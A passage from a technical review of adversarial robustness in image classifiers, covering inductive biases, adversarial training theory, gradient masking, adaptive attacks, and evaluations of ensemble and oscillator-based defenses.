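| Ordinary | 73.9% | 0.212 | 6.2 | 61.8% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 0.375 | 8.9 | 65.4% |
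| Teacher trained on edge drawings | 71.1% | 0.270 | 7.5 | 66.1% |
| Repainted images added | 72.2% | 0.428 | 6.5 | 62.3% |
| Random noise added | 74.4% | 0.258 | 11.5 | 62.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 0.572 | 24.1 | 50.6% |

Shape bias and resistance to attacks did not rise together. Repainted images doubled the shape-bias score but left the PGD score almost unchanged, while noise nearly doubled the PGD score and hardly affected shape bias. The event recordings weren't essential to the gain under attack, since a teacher trained on imitation recordings computed from ordinary photographs produced a student with a PGD score of 10.2.

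### Starting weights learned from a chosen prior

A designer who can describe a preference mathematically, but can't build it into a network, can use it to generate training tasks. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this with a preference for simple grammatical rules. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". They started with a Bayesian prior, which gives every rule a probability before the learner sees any data. Rules built from fewer parts had higher probabilities.

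They transferred the prior by meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw some training strings and test strings from that language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy to predict each next symbol in the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.
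4. Repeat with another language, for 25,000 rounds in all.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting starting weights on 56 languages, training the network on between 1 and 10,000 strings of each. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language and the network took at most five minutes, so the researchers could also train the network on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same idea to learning concepts from a few examples.

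*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire the prior. In a Bayesian learner, the prior is part of the objective and restrains the learner however long it trains. In this network, it affects only where training begins, and McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the training loss kept falling but the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a great variety of strings.

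They also object to the original test, which looked only at the 25 most frequent strings. In one of the languages, each string is n As followed by n Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct up to n = 45. The Bayesian program had found the exact rule, which works for any n.

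In the distribution that generated the strings, n exceeds 38 about once in five million draws. Random testing would almost never reveal the failure, but anyone can trigger it by writing 50 As followed by 50 Bs. Well and colleagues were testing generalization and did not call this an attack, but it exposes the same gap between performance on average inputs and on chosen ones.

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-learning gives the network reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. Training on a single formal language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language rewarded a useful mechanism. An imprecise counter would also explain why the network handles short strings of As and Bs but ends long ones too early.

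### Formal languages before natural text

Language models can learn useful mechanisms from formal languages too, without meta-learning. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained transformers on strings of brackets before training them on ordinary text. In the most effective language, every opening bracket must eventually close, but different kinds of brackets may cross, as in "([)]". Most grammatical dependencies in natural languages nest, but some also cross.

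A model with a billion parameters normally needed 1.63 billion tokens of text to reach a certain loss. When it was trained on brackets first, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. But training on brackets for too long made a smaller model worse at predicting text. The best amount for that model was about 500 training steps.

Several controls suggest that the structure of the bracket strings matters. Training first on random strings made the models worse. Strings that matched the frequencies of short bracket sequences, but didn't follow the rule for closing brackets, helped less than real bracket strings. A language in which the second half of each string copies the first didn't reduce the loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that a good language should have nested structure and a rule that transformers can learn well enough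 to apply to longer strings.

The researchers also looked for what the model carried over from the bracket training. An attention layer has several heads, which combine information from the text separately. After the bracket training, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. After the text training, the model did better with only these heads than with only the other half or a random half. The heads that had learned to match brackets were evidently still used for English grammar.

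The main measures were loss on ordinary text and accuracy in telling grammatical sentences from near-identical ungrammatical ones. Accuracy rose overall but fell for some constructions. Neither measure shows whether the training makes a model harder to mislead with distracting or malicious text.

### Worst-case training as a stated assumption

Adversarial training addresses attacks directly. The designer specifies a set of changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and training minimizes the adversarial risk over that set:

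minimize over θ the average of (maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget)

In a deep network, PGD or FGSM only approximates the maximum. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the maximum has an exact formula:

log(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every correct score, so training now favors weights with a small ‖w‖₁.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example of how this changes the solution. The example has two training points, x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, and a budget of 1/4. The classifier has no offset, so its boundary passes through the origin. Ordinary training moves toward the direction with the widest ℓ2 margin, which here points at x₁, while adversarial training moves toward the direction with the highest worst-case score. The table compares the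 two directions, with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 0) |
| Lowest score under attack | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change that flips an answer | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change that flips an answer | 0.559 | 0.5 |

Adversarial training puts no weight on the second number because the attacker can reduce it to zero in x₁, so a positive weight would add nothing to that point's worst-case score.

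Both classifiers give the right answer under every allowed change, so they have the same robust accuracy on these points. Adversarial training only widens the margin, and only in the norm the designer chose. The ordinary classifier is more robust against ℓ2 attacks.

### Slow convergence to the robust solution

Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the highest worst-case score, provided that some linear classifier withstands every allowed change to the training data. An earlier proof required step sizes too small for practical use. After t steps, the distance from the final direction is at most a constant times

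ln(ln t) / ln t

The two-point example shows that this rate can't be improved in general. The worst attack leaves x₂ with 1/4 in its second number, so training keeps increasing the weight on that number. This weight grows roughly as ln(ln t), while the first weight grows as ln t. The formula gives a distance of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. For comparison, the ordinary and adversarial solutions are 0.46 apart.

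Adversarial training can also be slow to reduce the loss. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps may make the loss jump around at first, but it eventually falls at every step. With a step size chosen for the planned number of steps, T, the loss can fall to roughly 1/T². Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training has no such general guarantee. For any ℓ∞ budget ε between 0 and 2 and any large enough T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size.

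The dataset contains one example, whose first number is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ numbers are each 1/(4T²). For T = 100, there are 1.6 billion of these small numbers, each 0.000025. An attacker can reduce them all to zero, so their weights should be zero. Gradient descent instead keeps overshooting zero in alternating directions. If the step size η is large, the first number contributes at most 4ηT to the worst-case score, and the small ones subtract at least ηεT²/2. With ε = 1 and T = 100, the first number adds at most 400η and the small ones subtract at least 5,000η.

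The example has to grow with T, so it is weak evidence about typical data. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, the loss approaches zero at a rate of about 1/t. But the theorem shows that no single step size rule works quickly on every dataset.

Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that level. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then gradually declined. Small random perturbations of the training images did not cause this decline, so it seems to depend on choosing the perturbations adversarially.

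### The optimizer's influence on robust generalization

Adversarial training specifies how a classifier should behave near its training examples. Many classifiers can meet that requirement, and the optimizer's implicit bias helps determine which one training produces. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, who call adversarial training robust empirical risk minimization, studied how this bias affects robust accuracy on new data.

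For linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, they describe the solution that gradient descent approaches as

minimize ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The first term comes from gradient descent and the second from the attack, and λ grows with the attack budget. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, replaces ‖w‖₂ with ‖w‖₁, so both terms favor the same kind of solution.

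The mismatch matters most when only a few inputs determine the label. If k of the d inputs determine it and the solution has a small ‖w‖₁, the attack adds a term proportional to εk to the theoretical bound on the error rate for new data. If the solution instead has a small ‖w‖₂, the term is proportional to ε√(kd). For k = 4 and d = 512, εk is 4ε and ε√(kd) is about 45ε. But when most inputs affect the label and each example has only a few nonzero values, a small ‖w‖₂ is better in theory, even under ℓ∞ attacks.

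Tsilivis and colleagues checked this in simulations with 512 inputs. When every input affected the label, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the drop in robust accuracy from training data to new data was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The theory had predicted a smaller difference for such data. Gradient descent did much better when the researchers replaced each weight with a difference of two squares, u² − v², which biases it toward a small ‖w‖₁. At the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand on the training data, all these methods approach the same solution.

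The theory doesn't determine which optimizer suits a deep network, so the researchers compared gradient descent with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 examples and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Both optimizers reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent did 4.11 points better on new digits. In convolutional networks that classified all ten digits, gradient descent did better, especially with few examples and large budgets.

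The optimizer may also contribute to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but starts to fall on new data. In the experiment with 2s and 7s, this happened with gradient descent but not with sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias, which has its strongest effect late in training, could explain the difference.

### Costs and current results

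Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation per update as ordinary training, because each update needs ten gradient calculations to find the perturbations and another to change the weights. A one-step attack such as FGSM only doubles the computation, but it approximates the worst case less well.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' VGG-16. Kihara and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-34 scored 66.0% on ImageNet, 7.9 points below the normally trained version, though it was also trained for fewer epochs and with less data augmentation.

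Protection against one kind of change may not extend to others and can make them more harmful. When Kihara and colleagues added fine-grained random noise to their test images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 29.6 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 1.5. But when they rotated the colors of the images, the adversarially trained network was 11.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, and on grayscale images the gap was 12.9 points. They suggest that a network trained to rely less on fine texture may depend more on color. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training likewise made networks less consistent when images were rotated.

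The objective also doesn't specify which visible evidence a network should use. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a variant of adversarial training that perturbs images to make the network more confident in the right answer, then trains it to give similar answers on attacked images. They found that these perturbations shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. Removing backgrounds greatly reduced accuracy for some ImageNet categories and improved it for others, so their method estimates for each image whether the background helps or misleads, and adjusts the training target accordingly. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

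Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 to 61.6% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2026. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that progress on standard tests had stagnated and that further gains relied mainly on extreme amounts of synthetic training data.

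## How claims of built-in robustness are tested

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so researchers keep looking for architectures that resist attacks without it. Unless a design has been proven robust, the main evidence for its robustness is that attacks fail, but an attack can also fail because its search method is poor. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. They fail if the gradient is zero, misleading or too noisy, even when inputs that fool the network lie well within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. They guard against it with adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defense.

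### Causes of gradient masking and their remedies

One reason a gradient-based attack can fail is saturation. If an engineer multiplies a classifier's final scores by 100, its answers and robustness margins stay the same, but a gap of 2 between the scores of the correct class and the next one becomes 200. The gradient of the usual loss is then proportional to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Using a different loss, such as the gap itself, avoids the problem because its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap grows. AutoAttack uses a version that divides the gap by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

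Other defenses include steps that have no useful slope. For example, a program might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defense to get its output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth substitute when it calculates the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel by at most 0.05, so the attacker can treat the rounded value as equal to the original and use a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

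Some networks are designed to have erratic gradients. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even a small change to the image can drastically change which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly. An attacker can instead use methods that need no gradient, such as Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that raise the loss.

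Randomness makes each gradient estimate unreliable. If the useful part of one pixel's gradient is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 10, a single calculation gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 calculations raises this to 67%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Long internal computations can make gradients extremely small or large, because the gradient is a product of one factor per step. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the problem in variables that the long computation leaves unchanged. Another remedy is to calculate gradients through a shorter version of the same computation.

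Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show how much measured robustness can depend on the gradient an attack uses. They tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step with an image generator before classifying the result. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers had reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, calculated the gradient directly through those steps and averaged it over 20 random passes. With this gradient, PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar accuracy, 45.83%, using the gradient of the full process.

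A technique for attacking defenses with one cause of gradient masking can be the wrong choice for another. A defense called DISCO kept 47.18% accuracy under BPDA, which approximates the gradient, but 0% under attacks that used its real gradient.

The last remedy, transfer, does not use the defended network's gradients. The attacker can make the images on a simplified copy of the defense that leaves out the part that masks the gradient, then try them on the defended network.

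### Warning signs and a record of broken defenses

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which has full access to the network.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
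- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of these signs doesn't prove that gradients are sound, because the checklist doesn't describe every kind of masking. Researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof.

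Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The developers of all nine claimed that their defenses resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the one developed by Mądry and colleagues held up about as well as they had claimed.

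Researchers responded to this lesson by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, but many of these tests were weak. By 2020 nearly all new defenses had been tested this way, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defenses, most of which had been through such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the defenders' own. Often the defenders had reused an attack designed for an older defense, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the input closer to a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own.

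### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardize

Automated tests are still useful as a shared minimum standard. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts a model as robust on an image only if all of them fail. Two are forms of PGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack.

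The PGD attacks set their own step size, so a researcher can't weaken them by choosing a bad one. As Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the step starts at twice the budget, and the attack checks its progress after 22%, 41% and 57% of the run and more often after that. It halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. AutoAttack-rand, a separate version for randomized networks, runs only two gradient attacks and averages each gradient over several random passes, 20 by default.

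RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted networks under the same rules, most prominently on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench* (2020), also offers a library of more than 80 robust models. The paper invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

A single standard budget has drawbacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are so large that simple detectors recognize almost all the altered images, and that AutoAttack gets less effective as image resolution increases. However, an adaptive attacker can target detectors too. Tramèr and colleagues got past many of them by imitating the internal features of ordinary images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image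 classifiers, found AutoAttack too strong to be informative about ordinary networks because it reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy.

### An ensemble that looks at several resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defense inspired by human vision. People see an object through constant small eye movements and at varying sharpness, while a classifier usually gets one sharp, still image. Their network receives a stack of four copies of each image, made at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and then enlarged to the same size. Each copy has its own random noise, small shift, and changes in contrast and color.

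The defense also uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to each layer and found that an attack on the final answer left most of the earlier layers' answers intact. They combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. The table shows an example with made-up scores, in which an attacker controls layer C.

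| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's top score | Dog, after subtracting the layer's top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer C | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Combined | average 1.7 | average 17.3 | median 0 | median −1 |

A plain average gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". (CrossMax also subtracts each class's highest score across layers, which is already zero here, and sometimes uses the third-highest score instead of the median.) But CrossMax also leaves useful information out of an attacker's gradient. A slight change to layer B's scores doesn't affect either median, so the gradient doesn't indicate that pushing layer B toward "dog" would eventually help.

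Without adversarial training, the strongest version of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack-rand. The CIFAR-100 result was about 5 points better than the best network on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 test images, so its margin of error is about 8 points. Attacks on the network also produced recognizable features of the target class instead of noise, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of robustness.

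Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its published code and found strong evidence of masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random choices. They also changed the network's last layer to guarantee that every image had a fooling image nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

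They then built a stronger attack step by step. The main step was to attack a copy of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, and transfer the resulting images to the real defense. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
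| Same, transferred from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging over random passes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more passes and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this evaluation ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so changes could add up to 160/255. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

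Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. Some successful attacks within the budget seemed to change what people saw too. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, labeled an altered image of a house as a road, which matched the network's output. Fort showed only two such images, too few to establish how often this happens. If it is common, some of the inputs counted as errors are not adversarial, because the right answer is no longer clear to people.

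In the corrected results, the defense is somewhat robust, but far less than AutoAttack suggested. The network also produced recognizable perturbations but was still easy to fool, which is a reason not to treat such perturbations as evidence of robustness.

### A network of coupled oscillators

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary neurons with oscillators. Each oscillator is a list of N numbers with a total length of 1, so for N = 2 it is a point on a circle, which an angle θ describes. In the simplest case, the angle changes at each step by an amount proportional to

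ω + (pull of the image) + Σ J · sin(θ′ − θ)

Here ω is the oscillator's own rotation, θ′ is the angle of a neighbor and J is the learned strength of the connection. A neighbor 30 degrees ahead with J = 1 pulls the oscillator toward itself with a strength of 0.5. Connected oscillators can therefore pull one another toward the same angle, which might correct the disturbance if an attacker shifts a few of them. Later layers use only the oscillators' relative directions.

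In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues added a stage of training without labels, in which the network learns to predict its internal representation of one altered copy of an image from its representation of another copy. They then trained the network on labeled images as usual, with no adversarial examples. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack-rand with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
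|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive training | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Oscillators, N = 2 | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Oscillators, N = 2, with predictive training | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| Oscillators, N = 4, with predictive training | 92.1% | 0.03% |

The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 50.4%. For comparison, two leading adversarially trained networks scored 73.7% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack, and training the one that scored 73.7% took 358 times as much computation as training this network.

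The effect appears only in a narrow range of settings. Every robust network had N = 2. Running the oscillators for five steps per layer instead of three lowered clean accuracy to 65.4% and robust accuracy to 54.1%. In other trials, two networks with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%, which suggests either an error in the table or a result that varies greatly between training runs.

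Habibi and colleagues conjecture that oscillators on a circle (N = 2) have too little freedom to follow an attack, while oscillators in four dimensions have enough. But Miyato and colleagues observed that N = 2 oscillators fluctuate noisily from step to step, which could also make the gradient hard to follow. Oscillation has masked gradients before, in *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022), which attributes its defense to gradients so steep that they become unstable.

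The oscillators also start from random positions, so runs on the same image can differ. In one trial, Habibi and colleagues fixed the starting positions and still measured 76.8% robust accuracy. The random starts are therefore not the main reason that attacks fail, but unstable dynamics remain a possible reason. Habibi and colleagues appear to have used only the two gradient attacks of AutoAttack-rand for this trial, although the full standard test can be run on a network without randomness.

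They ran three other kinds of attack on the main network.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack-rand, averaging over 20 random passes | 76.6% |
| PGD with 100 steps and 5 restarts, averaging over 5 passes | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | 81.8% |
| Transfer of PGD images from a ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative. But the transferred images, made without access to the oscillator network, did better than the gradient attacks, which is one of the five warning signs. For roughly 6% of test images, AutoAttack-rand missed a fooling image that existed within the budget. For now, 70.6% is therefore a better upper limit on accuracy under attack than 76.6%, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

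None of these attacks was designed specifically for the oscillators. An attacker could average over hundreds of passes, or transfer images from a closely related network that is easier to attack, as Zhang and colleagues did with the ensemble. The version with N = 4 is an obvious candidate for that related network.

The comparison with earlier randomized defenses is also weak. Habibi and colleagues report an improvement of 5.3 points over DiffPure, for which they list an accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack-rand. They cite Lee and Kim to support using this test, but Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging instead, because it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%.

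### A checklist for comparing biases

To show that one inductive bias makes networks more robust than another, a comparison should meet these conditions.

- The networks have about the same clean accuracy. A classifier that always answers "cat" can't be fooled into changing its answer, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues made one such comparison by training ResNets on noisy images. At 85.2% clean accuracy, a ResNet kept 22.3% under attack, while an oscillator network with 84.6% clean accuracy kept 64.9%.
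- They have the same training data and about the same amount of computation. Leading adversarially trained networks use up to hundreds of millions of generated images, so their scores don't show what adversarial training could achieve with the resources of the oscillator network.
- The test covers several budgets. If one network's margins are around 1/255 and another's around 4/255, both score close to zero at 8/255, but a test at 2/255 separates them. Very large budgets should bring accuracy down to zero, and if they don't, the attack is faulty.
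- It covers more than one norm, because protection under one may not carry over to another.
- It includes enough images and several training runs. Telling 70% from 72% robust accuracy takes about 4,200 test images per network if the samples are independent.
- Each network faces an adaptive attack designed for it, with similar effort on both sides. The equivariant networks that Wang, Uddin and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD haven't met this condition. The final score should count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. If two attacks each fool 30 of 100 images and 10 of these are the same, each attack alone suggests 70% robust accuracy, but the correct figure is at most 50%.
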